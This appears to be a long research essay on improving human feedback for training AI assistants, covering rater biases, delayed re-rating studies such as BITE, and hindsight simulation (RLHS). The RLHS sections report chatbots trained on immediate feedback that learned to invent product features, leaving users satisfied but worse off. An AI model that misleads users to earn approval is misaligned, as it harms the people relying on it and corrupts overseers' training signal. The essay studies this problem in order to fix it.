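Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, suspected that people overestimate the effect of an event because they think about it and forget everything else that will be going on. To test a simple remedy, they asked football fans at two American universities to predict how happy they would be after an upcoming game between their teams. Some fans first filled in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, the "diary", in which they estimated how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and studying on a particular day shortly after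 the game.

The fans who had filled in the diary expected the result to affect them less over the following days, which made their predictions more accurate. In a second study, by the Monday or Tuesday after a game, fans were no happier if their team had won. When asked what they had been thinking about, they mentioned the game in only 3 of 283 answers.

A third study followed the same people before and after a game their team won. The figures show their happiness compared with their usual level, on a nine-point scale.

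| | Predicted for the day after a win | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | 1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | 0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The diary appeared to remove more than half of the error, but the study had only 27 participants, and the difference in error between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The choice of event also favored the diary. A football game has almost no effect on happiness two days later, so anything that made fans predict smaller effects would have made them more accurate. The Happier Lives Institute notes that unemployment does affect happiness, even if people overestimate for how long. A rater who thinks about all the meals and television in the user's future might underestimate how bad it would be for the user to run out of money.

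The football studies nevertheless suggest that the obvious instruction, "consider the consequences of quitting," could backfire because it directs raters' attention to quitting, which they are probably already thinking about too much. The diary questions did not mention the game.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Developers often ask raters to explain their choices, hoping to make them more careful. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that this can have the opposite effect. They had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for the others.

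In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. As before, students who analyzed their reasons made choices that matched expert opinion less well, and so did students who rated every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler think giving reasons draws attention to the wrong features, while rating many features makes the options seem more alike. The second effect could be a problem for developers who give raters long checklists.

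Experts' taste in jam is a questionable standard, since there is nothing wrong with preferring a jam they dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, instead used people's own later satisfaction. They let 43 female students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were paintings by Monet or Van Gogh, and others were humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope. Of the students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, 64% chose a painting, compared with 95% of those who first wrote about something else.

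About 25 days later, the researchers called the students and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. Those who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied. The researchers' explanation is that it is easier to say what is funny about a cat than what is beautiful about a Monet, so writing down reasons led students to give the cat more weight until their usual taste returned.

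The poster study is small, but unlike most research on rating instructions, it measured how people later judged what they chose. A more reflective procedure changed people's choices for the worse, by their own later judgment.

The evidence doesn't show that raters should go with their gut. The MIT Press Reader points out that most of the jam tasters gave their reasons only after trying all five jams, when they might have mixed up the flavors. It also describes a study of almost 400 people that tested whether distraction leads to better decisions than careful thought. About 60% chose the best option whichever way they decided. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

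Advice about a job is also easier to put into words than the taste of jam. If answer B covers health insurance and answer A doesn't, writing down this relevant fact is unlikely to mislead a rater. The risk is greater for qualities such as tone, or whether someone who is upset would take in the answer. A rater who has to justify every choice may ignore these because they are hard to explain. Developers could reduce the risk by asking what each answer gets right or leaves out, rather than why the rater likes it.

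### Judging two answers side by side

Raters usually see two answers together, even though a user usually sees only one. In 2004 the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang described the resulting error as distinction bias. People comparing two options side by side tend to overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one. A shopper choosing between two televisions may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture, then never notice the sharpness at home, where there is no other screen to compare it with.

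In a study of student housing covered by the Happier Lives Institute, students about to be randomly assigned to dormitories expected the buildings' physical features to affect their happiness more than the social features, even though they said social features mattered more when asked directly. The buildings differed a lot physically but little socially, so the students focused mainly on the physical differences when comparing them.

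Preference data could have the same flaw. Suppose the assistant writes two versions of answer B, one with six questions for the user to settle and one with nine. The version with nine looks more thorough when the two are side by side, so most raters might pick it. But a user who received only one version would probably find it about as useful as the other. The preference model would learn to score longer lists higher, and the assistant would learn to write them. Telling raters to consider the consequences might even make this worse, by encouraging them to find importance in a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

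According to Hsee and Zhang, distinction bias mainly affects differences of degree, such as nine questions against six. It should distort the comparison between A and B less, because they differ in kind, with one encouraging the user and the other helping them plan. Seeing B as well also makes it obvious that A never mentions savings, which a rater who saw only A might not notice.

Developers could avoid the bias by showing each rater one answer and comparing the average scores. This is closer to the user's experience, but raters use scales differently (one person's 5 may be another's 7), so developers would need more ratings to detect the same difference. Alternatively, they could keep the side-by-side comparison and add an option such as "a user would hardly notice the difference".

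### Three instructions for the job example

Here is how a developer might adapt the question used by Cheng and colleagues:

> Suppose the user wants to work out for themselves whether to quit. Which answer would help them more?

This should favor B, which tells the user what to calculate and what to find out. But the developer has decided for the user that they want to work it out alone. Someone who has thought about quitting for months and wants a frank opinion would be worse off. The assistant might also learn to ask questions instead of giving information, because a list of questions looks like respect for the user's judgment. It would be safer to use this wording only for prompts where the user sounds undecided.

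A more direct instruction would mention results without favoring a particular style of answer:

> Suppose the user acts on each answer. Which is more likely to leave them better off in a year? If it depends on facts you don't have, choose "can't tell".

This should reduce the credit A gets for its warmth. But a paid rater doesn't know the user's circumstances, and may rely instead on a general opinion about quitting jobs. If most raters are cautious, the assistant would learn to discourage risks even when the user has prepared well. Raters might also override their own judgment to teach the assistant the norms they want it to have, as people who believed they were training an AI sometimes did in research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The "can't tell" option would reveal how often raters are guessing, though honest raters might choose it so often that little usable data remained.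 An assistant trained on people's forecasts could also learn to make its advice seem likely to turn out well, even when it isn't.

The football diary suggests a third instruction:

> Before choosing, describe an ordinary Wednesday six months from now, once for a user who quit and once for a user who stayed.

Raters comparing two answers to a user who is thinking of resigning could be asked to imagine an ordinary Wednesday in the user's life six months after following each answer. This should give less weight to the relief of resigning and the shock of the first month without pay, because neither is likely to take up much of that day. The exercise would take several minutes per comparison, and the rater would have to invent most of the day. One rater might picture the user in a new office and another might picture them filling in job applications at home, so their ratings would depend partly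 on which day they imagined. Users could describe a more realistic day because they know their own circumstances, and accounts from people who have left similar jobs would help both raters and users. But if both Wednesdays consist mainly of meals, chores and television, raters may conclude that it hardly matters which answer the user gets, and choose the one that is nicer to read.

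## Asking users to rate again later

A rater who imagines the user's life six months after quitting has to invent most of it. The developer could instead ask the user to rate the same answer again after time has passed or results have appeared. The user would no longer have to predict what will happen, but the second rating can differ from the first for reasons that have little to do with how good the answer was.

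### How BITE asks twice

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a Chrome extension that collects such ratings from users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model assigns each conversation one of nine topics, including shopping, travel, homework and careers, or none. If a topic fits, a pop-up asks the user to rate the conversation on five-point scales for usefulness, clarity, relevance, accuracy, trustworthiness and harmlessness.

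BITE then checks the emails that the user opens in Gmail. When an email has the same topic as an earlier conversation, the program measures how many words the two texts share. If C is the set of different words in the conversation and E is the set in the email, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C \cup E|}$$

BITE treats a score above 0.5 as a sign that the user has acted on the conversation. It then shows the user the original question and answer, with a summary of their related activity. The user answers whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate it differently. They can also choose to share their browsing history from between the two ratings.

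The threshold is hard to reach. If a conversation contains 300 different words and an email contains 100, the score can't exceed 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word of the email appears in the conversation. A short booking confirmation would therefore not prompt a second rating after a long chat about hotels. The language model also makes mistakes in the sorting step, where it chose the right topic for 77% of 200 test conversations.

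An email can also show that the user did something, but not how it turned out. In the researchers' example, a student plans a summer trip with ChatGPT, and BITE asks for her second rating when the booking confirmation arrives. By then she has compared prices on other websites, which is useful, but she hasn't yet seen the city.

### Two weeks with eight people

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how the second ratings differed from the first.

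| Rating | Changed | Rose | Fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.083 |

Every average rating got worse, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. The p-values look surprisingly high given the counts. If the 71 pairs of ratings were independent, a split of 29 to 0 for clarity would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The usual approximation for this test gives a p-value of 0.068 when only four people change, all in the same direction, so the researchers probably averaged each person's ratings before testing. That would be sensible, because one person with a lot of homework questions can contribute many similar changes, but it would mean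 that the result for trust comes from at most eight people.

This result also comes from one of five tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A simple correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory and interpret them cautiously.

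Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, shopping about 10% and travel about 6%, so the study provides little evidence about advice on purchases or careers. All the participants were regular AI users. Most importantly, nobody re-rated answers after a similar delay without new information, so some of the 32 falls in trust might have happened even if the participants had never acted on an answer or checked anything.

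### Four reasons a rating can change

When users change a rating later, developers hope it is because they have learned new facts. One BITE participant, a realtor, confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy. A colleague replied that the policy was no longer in force, and the realtor confirmed this elsewhere and thought less of the answer. New facts can also raise a rating. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with an AI, then gave its answer higher scores for relevance and accuracy.

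A person may also start judging an answer by a different standard without learning anything new about it. One participant noticed how readily chatbots affirm people, partly because BITE's surveys kept asking about feedback from the AI, and became more critical of supportive answers. If several participants reacted this way, their trust would have fallen even if the answers were as good as they had first seemed. To check for this, a developer could have people re-rate a fixed set of answers to other people's questions, since they will have learned nothing new about those answers. If these ratings also fall, the raters have probably become stricter. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a similar design, in which people label the same texts before and after a long labeling job.

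A third reason is that memory fades. After three weeks, the user with the job may remember that answer B was "the cold one" and forget that it mentioned health insurance. BITE deals with this by showing the original text again. People may also quickly forget which answer they preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected reply for things their chosen reply didn't contain. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, or trusted the page over their memory. Even so, "Do you still prefer the answer you chose?" is a poor question if the user has to remember which answer that was.

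Finally, ratings can be randomly inconsistent. The same person may choose A one day and B another, even with the same facts, standards and text. AI judges make it possible to see this randomness separately from other causes, because the model doesn't change between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models reversed about 14% of their verdicts when they compared the same answers again. The reversals were concentrated in a few questions. For half the questions, the rate was at most 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for the worst question it was about 50%.

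### How consistent people are

Test-retest reliability is how consistently people rate the same thing twice when nothing relevant has changed in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured something close to this for AI answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

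When users rated the same pairs of answers again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so fewer than 32% of the choices were full reversals. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and some people may have learned something relevant in those three days. The researchers nevertheless considered the weaker preferences too unreliable and left them out when training and testing their preference model.

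Suppose 100 users prefer answer A on Monday. After they have acted on it, the developer asks again, and 35 no longer prefer A. The developer might be tempted to treat all 35 changes as corrections. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many people would have changed their choice anyway:

| | If 10% change without news | If 32% change without news |
|---|---|---|
| Changes expected anyway | 10 | 32 |
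| Extra changes | 25 | 3 |
| Share of the 35 changes that news could explain | 71% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that news adds to the ordinary changes and doesn't prevent any of them. In the first column, the later ratings clearly contain new information, though the developer can't tell which 25 people had learned something. In the second column, the developer would be training the assistant mostly on noise, and an excess of three people out of 100 could be due to chance. To measure the ordinary rate of change, a developer could ask a random group of users to re-rate their answers before they have had time to act.

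If a developer follows up on every rating, random inconsistency should produce about as many rises as falls, so it doesn't explain why trust fell so much more often than it rose in the BITE study. But it can look like disappointment if the developer follows up only on answers that users liked. Suppose ratings average 3.5 out of 5 and have the same spread both times, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.6 when nothing has happened in between. Someone who first gave a 5 will then give, on average,

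$$3.5 + 0.6 \times (5 - 3.5) = 4.4$$

The drop of 0.6 points would appear even if every answer were excellent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

It isn't always obvious whether a change is random. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset for pairs of nearly identical exchanges with an AI that the same person had scored. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100, which suggests they had no real opinion about it. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Perhaps the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Similarly, the user who compares A and B could think mainly about warmth one day and savings the next.

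Discarding raters who often contradict themselves can change the result as well as reduce the noise. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

Reliability also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who judged the similarity of two AI answers twice were very consistent, even after a long delay and with the answers in reverse order. A developer therefore needs to measure reliability for the actual question, such as "Did this answer help you decide?", instead of relying on a result from another task.

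### Judging advice by how it turned out

Even if the test group shows that ordinary inconsistency is low, so most changes reflect what users have learned, users may still draw the wrong conclusion from the new information. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result shows nothing about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind the decisions in 15 medical cases. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man recovered and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor knew the same odds in both versions. Across all the matched cases, decisions scored 0.70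 higher after a success than after a failure.

Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people each saw only one version of the heart case. The outcome's effect was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the patient or the doctor had made the decision. It was still 0.64 among people who believed the outcome should not affect their judgment. Telling users to ignore luck would probably not be enough.

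Two people with equal savings might both receive answer B, follow its plan and quit their jobs. One might find work within a month while the other is still looking a year later because their industry has collapsed. The second person will probably rate the answer lower, although neither they nor the assistant could have foreseen the collapse.

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. A bad result can suggest that the decision-maker overlooked something the judge doesn't know about. Results also help people learn the odds over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows roughly how many are red. A developer with thousands of re-ratings can learn in the same way, because good and bad luck partly cancel out in the averages. But thumbs ratings don't record how much someone gained or lost, so investment advice that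 makes nine users in ten slightly richer and ruins the tenth could get 90% approval.

### "It should have warned me"

Knowing a result can change how likely people think it was in the first place. This is hindsight bias, which differs from outcome bias, where the result affects how people judge a decision even when they know the odds. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one experiment, people read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some then estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Others first read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true. On average, people who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British won thought the passage had implied a 57% chance.

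Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using different events and endings. In every one, people who had read that an ending happened thought it more likely than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading the ending also changed which facts people thought mattered. For example, the British officers' slowness to learn caution seemed more important to people who believed that the British had won. In a second experiment, people tried to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

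Later studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, the one most like asking users to disregard what they have since learned.

A user whose job search took ten months may feel that the delay was predictable and blame the assistant for not warning them. If answer B gave six warnings and only the one about health insurance mattered, the user may also feel that B buried the important point among five trivial ones. An assistant trained on such complaints would learn to give more and more warnings, because any of them might later seem essential. A developer could reduce this problem by recording what the user expected at the time. If the user wrote on Monday that they expected to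 find work in three months, and a typical search took that long, the later complaint reflects bad luck more than the quality of the answer.

### Remembering one's own choice too kindly

People also tend to remember an option they chose as better than it was. To test this, Mather, Shafir and Johnson, in *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), had students choose between two imaginary roommates, each with five good features and five bad ones. One was good at resolving conflicts but often passed out drunk at parties, while the other had a car to lend but poor table manners. After five to 45 minutes of doing something else, the students saw a list of features and tried to remember which roommate had each one.

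Their mistakes favored the roommate they had chosen, especially about good features. In one version, students credited their chosen roommate with good features that neither description had mentioned. They had never seen these features, so paying more attention to them while choosing can't explain the mistakes. The students showed the same bias when they chose between job candidates or blind dates.

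A user who took answer A's advice to go freelance may later remember that A also discussed savings, when only B did. Showing both answers again should prevent much of this, but showing the user's first rating again could make it worse. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely told some people that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and their memories then favored that option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was therefore right to hide people's earlier choices. Showing the answers again doesn't help when the choice has changed what the user cares about. A user who is happy freelancing may sincerely approve of A even after rereading it in full.

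These errors don't cancel out. Favorable memories raise later ratings of advice that people followed, hindsight makes people harsher about advice that left something out, and outcome bias can raise or lower ratings. The balance will vary by topic, so a developer can't correct for all three by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Who answers the second time

A later rating also requires the user to reply. In the BITE study, 111 of the 182 conversations never received a second rating. Some participants may have dismissed the prompt, as BITE allowed them to. In other cases, no matching email arrived, the user acted in person, or nothing had happened by the end of the two weeks. Participants could earn up to $100, including bonuses for regular check-ins, so ordinary users would probably reply less often.

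Missing replies can leave the true approval rate very uncertain. Suppose people approved of the answer the second time in 80% of the 71 completed pairs, or about 57 of the 182 conversations. The true approval rate would be 31% if everyone who didn't reply would have disapproved, and 92% if they would all have approved.

The people who reply will usually differ from those who don't. Someone whose new career is going well may enjoy answering a survey about it, while someone who has run out of money may have cancelled their subscription to the assistant. But users with a grievance may be more eager to reply than satisfied ones. BITE's second ratings also come mainly from people who thought an answer was good enough to act on, because those who rejected it never make the booking or purchase that would produce an email.

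Developers can check whether the people who replied gave similar first ratings to those who didn't. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but people who gave the same first rating may have had very different experiences since. Choosing a small random sample of users and paying them well enough that almost all of them reply would be more informative, even if it meant getting 100 replies from 110 people instead of 1,000 from 20,000.

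### How long to wait

The best time to ask is after the user has seen the main results but can still connect them to the answer. For a recipe, that is the same evening or the next morning. One BITE participant thought a recipe looked useful until they tried to cook it. They had to look up part of it on YouTube, and the meal was smaller than they expected. A rating given before cooking would have missed both problems, and a month later the participant might have forgotten which step was confusing.

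Users need longer to judge advice about what to buy. They can't judge the product when the order is confirmed, because it hasn't arrived, and the first day of use mostly shows whether it works. The owner of a vacuum cleaner probably needs a few weeks of ordinary cleaning to know whether it is too heavy for the stairs. If the developer also wants the rating to help the user, it should ask for the rating before the return deadline. Asking again after a year could show whether the product lasts, but a breakdown by then might be due to poor manufacturing rather than bad advice.

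No single date is best for asking a user to rate advice about a career decision again. Two weeks after quitting, the user is still enjoying the relief and has hardly touched their savings. After six months they know how the search is going, and after two years they know much more about the new job, but the economy, their health and their family have also affected how things turned out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that career decisions take longer than their study lasted. A developer could ask after one month whether the answer had left out anything the user needed to decide, and after six and twelve months how things had turned out. Luck would affect the first response less, but the later ones would be closer to the user's long-run interests.

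Fixing these dates in advance is better than waiting for a sign that something has happened. If the developer asks only when the user receives a job offer, every rating will come from someone who got one. But by the time the twelve-month ratings arrive, the developer will probably have replaced the model that gave the advice. The ratings could still show which kinds of advice people later regret, but they would arrive too late to stop a bad update like the one OpenAI withdrew within days.

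### Mistakes that users never discover

Later re-ratings are better at revealing actions people regret than false beliefs they still hold. If the assistant writes a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it, the user soon learns from the reply whether that was a good idea. People often get no such evidence that a belief is false. The realtor in the BITE study found out about the policy only because a colleague happened to know about it and spoke up. If the colleague had stayed silent, the realtor would probably have given the answer the same high rating twice. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users went on approving of conversations after adopting false beliefs.

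Suppose 100 users send a message they should not have sent, and another 100 accept a false claim about the law. If 70 of the first group and 5 of the second discover the mistake, and half of each group reply to the survey, the developer will hear from about 35 people who regret the message but only two or three who know the claim was false. The survey would make the messages look like a much bigger problem, even if the false claims did more damage.

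A consistency check can't find these cases either. Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably list stability over time as one sign that a rating reflects a genuine preference, but a genuine preference can be mistaken. The tenant who recovers the deposit and never learns that the law entitled them to twice as much might rate the assistant 5 out of 5 after a day, a month and a year. Those ratings would have perfect test-retest reliability, but the developer would need to check the law to discover what the answer left out.

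## Showing raters simulated outcomes before they rate

A later re-rating can take months, and it misses any mistake the user never discovers. A developer could instead have a computer model simulate the likely result of following each answer, and show it to raters before they choose. This avoids the wait, and the simulation can include facts the user might never learn.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A 2024 version of *RLHS* also proposed simulation, and its theoretical analysis considered the hindsight people gain when a developer waits before asking for feedback.

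### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates practical advice has to guess how useful it will be, and the advice itself affects the guess. If a chatbot exaggerates a product's good points, the customer expects a better purchase and rates the answer higher, so training on such ratings rewards exaggeration. Liang and colleagues want ratings to depend on a prediction that the answer can't affect.

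Foresight value is the result expected under the user's own beliefs after the exchange:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here s is the facts about the world, such as a television's resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after reading the answer. The function b gives the probabilities the user then assigns to the possible facts. EU(s, z) is how well things would go for the user, on average, if the facts were s and they acted as someone in state z would. The formula averages EU(s, z) over the possible facts, giving more weight to those the user thinks are more likely.

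Hindsight value is the result expected under a world model that isn't given the answer. A world model is a program that predicts the consequences of people's actions, and in this research it is another language model.

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W(\cdot \mid z_W)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

P_W gives the world model's probabilities, and z_W is the information it has, which excludes the conversation. The user's state of mind z appears in both formulas because the answer influences what the user does next. A customer who believes a false claim will still buy the product, but the claim no longer affects how good the purchase looks to the rater.

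### A television without 8K resolution

Suppose a user will only buy a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture, and none of the televisions on offer has it. A chatbot falsely says that one does. The user becomes 90% sure of this and buys it. If a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1, the foresight value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

The true result is −1. If the chatbot had answered honestly, the user would have bought nothing and scored 0.

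| | False answer | Honest answer | Answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Buys the television | Buys nothing | |
| Foresight value | 0.8 | 0 | False |
| Hindsight value, if the world model knows the resolution | −1 | 0 | Honest |

The last row depends on what data the world model has. If it has none on this television and assigns 8K resolution a probability of p, the purchase has a hindsight value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.2 this is −0.6, and the honest answer still gets the higher reward. At p = 0.6 it is 0.2, and training rewards the false answer again.

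Liang and colleagues argue that a world model can contain errors and still be safe to use, because the errors don't depend on the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the prediction. They are right about the prediction, but the chatbot still influences what people buy. If the world model overrates a brand, training will reward the chatbot for sending customers to that brand.

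### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in an online shop, a restaurant recommendation service and a course advice service. In each, a customer could choose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, and the chatbot had a table of these that the customer couldn't see. The table left some features unspecified, so the chatbot could either report that the information was missing or make it up.

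The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small, older models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop whose service it preferred. In the standard version it based this choice on the conversations alone, while in the hindsight version it first saw the simulated outcome, such as whether its purchase met its requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting, none of them from people.

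They measured what they call true utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable purchase. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays 1,860 dollars when the cheapest suitable television costs 1,438 scores 0.77. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the online shop after training with a reward model.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
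|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the first chatbot's customers bought something unsuitable. Its customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The other two chatbots' customers did slightly better on average than if they had bought nothing.

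The small loss from using a weaker simulator is encouraging, but the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement, which is much easier than predicting how someone's life will go.

Training on hindsight feedback in the shop also made Llama-3-8B somewhat more accurate on other tasks. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. It improved less on a test of how far it changed its answers to suit a user's stated preferences, where its score fell from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

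Liang and colleagues tested whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones by having 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The model agreed with the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten pairs are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about one time in nine.

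### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 Americans. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Each person needed an item with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item had the feature, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the item.

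| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good, but the second ratings differed by more than a point. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). The p-value may overstate the certainty, because it treats the participants as independent although they shared ten scenarios and read replies generated in advance. But Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so one or two unusual products probably don't explain the result.

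People who gave the hindsight chatbot high immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, while immediate ratings of the other chatbot had no clear relationship to purchase quality. This makes sense if customers can judge an answer fairly well when its facts are true.

The study shows that training on simulated outcomes can produce a chatbot that serves people better in a shop like this. But the participants learned real facts about the products, so the study doesn't show how human raters respond to simulated outcomes, which may be wrong, or whether a model trained on their responses would improve.

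The human evidence also comes from a single study, which was run by the people who designed the method and took most participants about five minutes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth, in tests that included data from the online shop. This supports the original account of the problem, but it doesn't test whether showing raters simulated outcomes helps.

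Results from simulated training can also depend on details of the set-up. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a LessWrong post, re-examined a different study, in which RLHF appeared to teach models to mislead people. The post investigated only one setting, where the effect it found in simulation came entirely from problems with the set-up, and it did not repeat the study's experiments with people. It is not evidence against hindsight simulation, but it is a good reason for another team to repeat the work on the online shop.

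### What the participants couldn't reconsider

In the study, the researchers set the requirement and did not prompt participants to consider whether 8K resolution was worth wanting, so participants could learn from hindsight only whether the product met the requirement. A real shopper might watch the new television for a month, notice no difference from the old one and wish they had spent less. They might not endorse the chatbot's advice on reflection, even though the chatbot had told the truth and the television met the requirement.

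Assigning requirements did let the researchers measure true utility without deciding what was good for anyone. They couldn't have done this for the user who wants to know whether to quit a job, since that user may be unsure how much security matters to them. Showing the user a simulated year of freelancing might help them decide, but it might also change what they want, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

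Buyers also learned nothing in hindsight about the items they had passed over. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at 950 and 770 dollars, but the chatbot trained on hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A and paid 180 dollars more than necessary, yet the purchase scored 0.81 on the researchers' measure. Because A did have adjustable racks, the customer had no reason to complain, and a rater who saw only that outcome would have no reason to mark the answer down.

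Someone who leaves without buying learns even less. If the chatbot wrongly says that no television has 8K resolution, the user goes home and never finds out that one did. The tenant who was owed twice the deposit is in the same position. Simulation could help because a developer can show raters facts that the user would never have discovered. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on "oracle hindsight", which gives the simulated customer the full set of information, so the dishwasher customer would know about option B. But for the tenant, a simulator would need more accurate legal information than the assistant had.

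### Simulating a career

For the job question, a simulator has to predict what will happen to people who quit and people who stay, because it has no table to consult. Ordinary statistical methods are poor at predicting people's lives. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to use more than 15,000 pieces of information about American children and their families, collected from birth to age nine, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including health, school suspensions and household income. They trained thousands of models for each outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate models usually did little better than a very simple method.

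Language models can improve on this somewhat. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany to predict the next event, such as a job change, a marriage or a diagnosis. It predicted the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. It was less accurate for people in their twenties, when many are making decisions about work.

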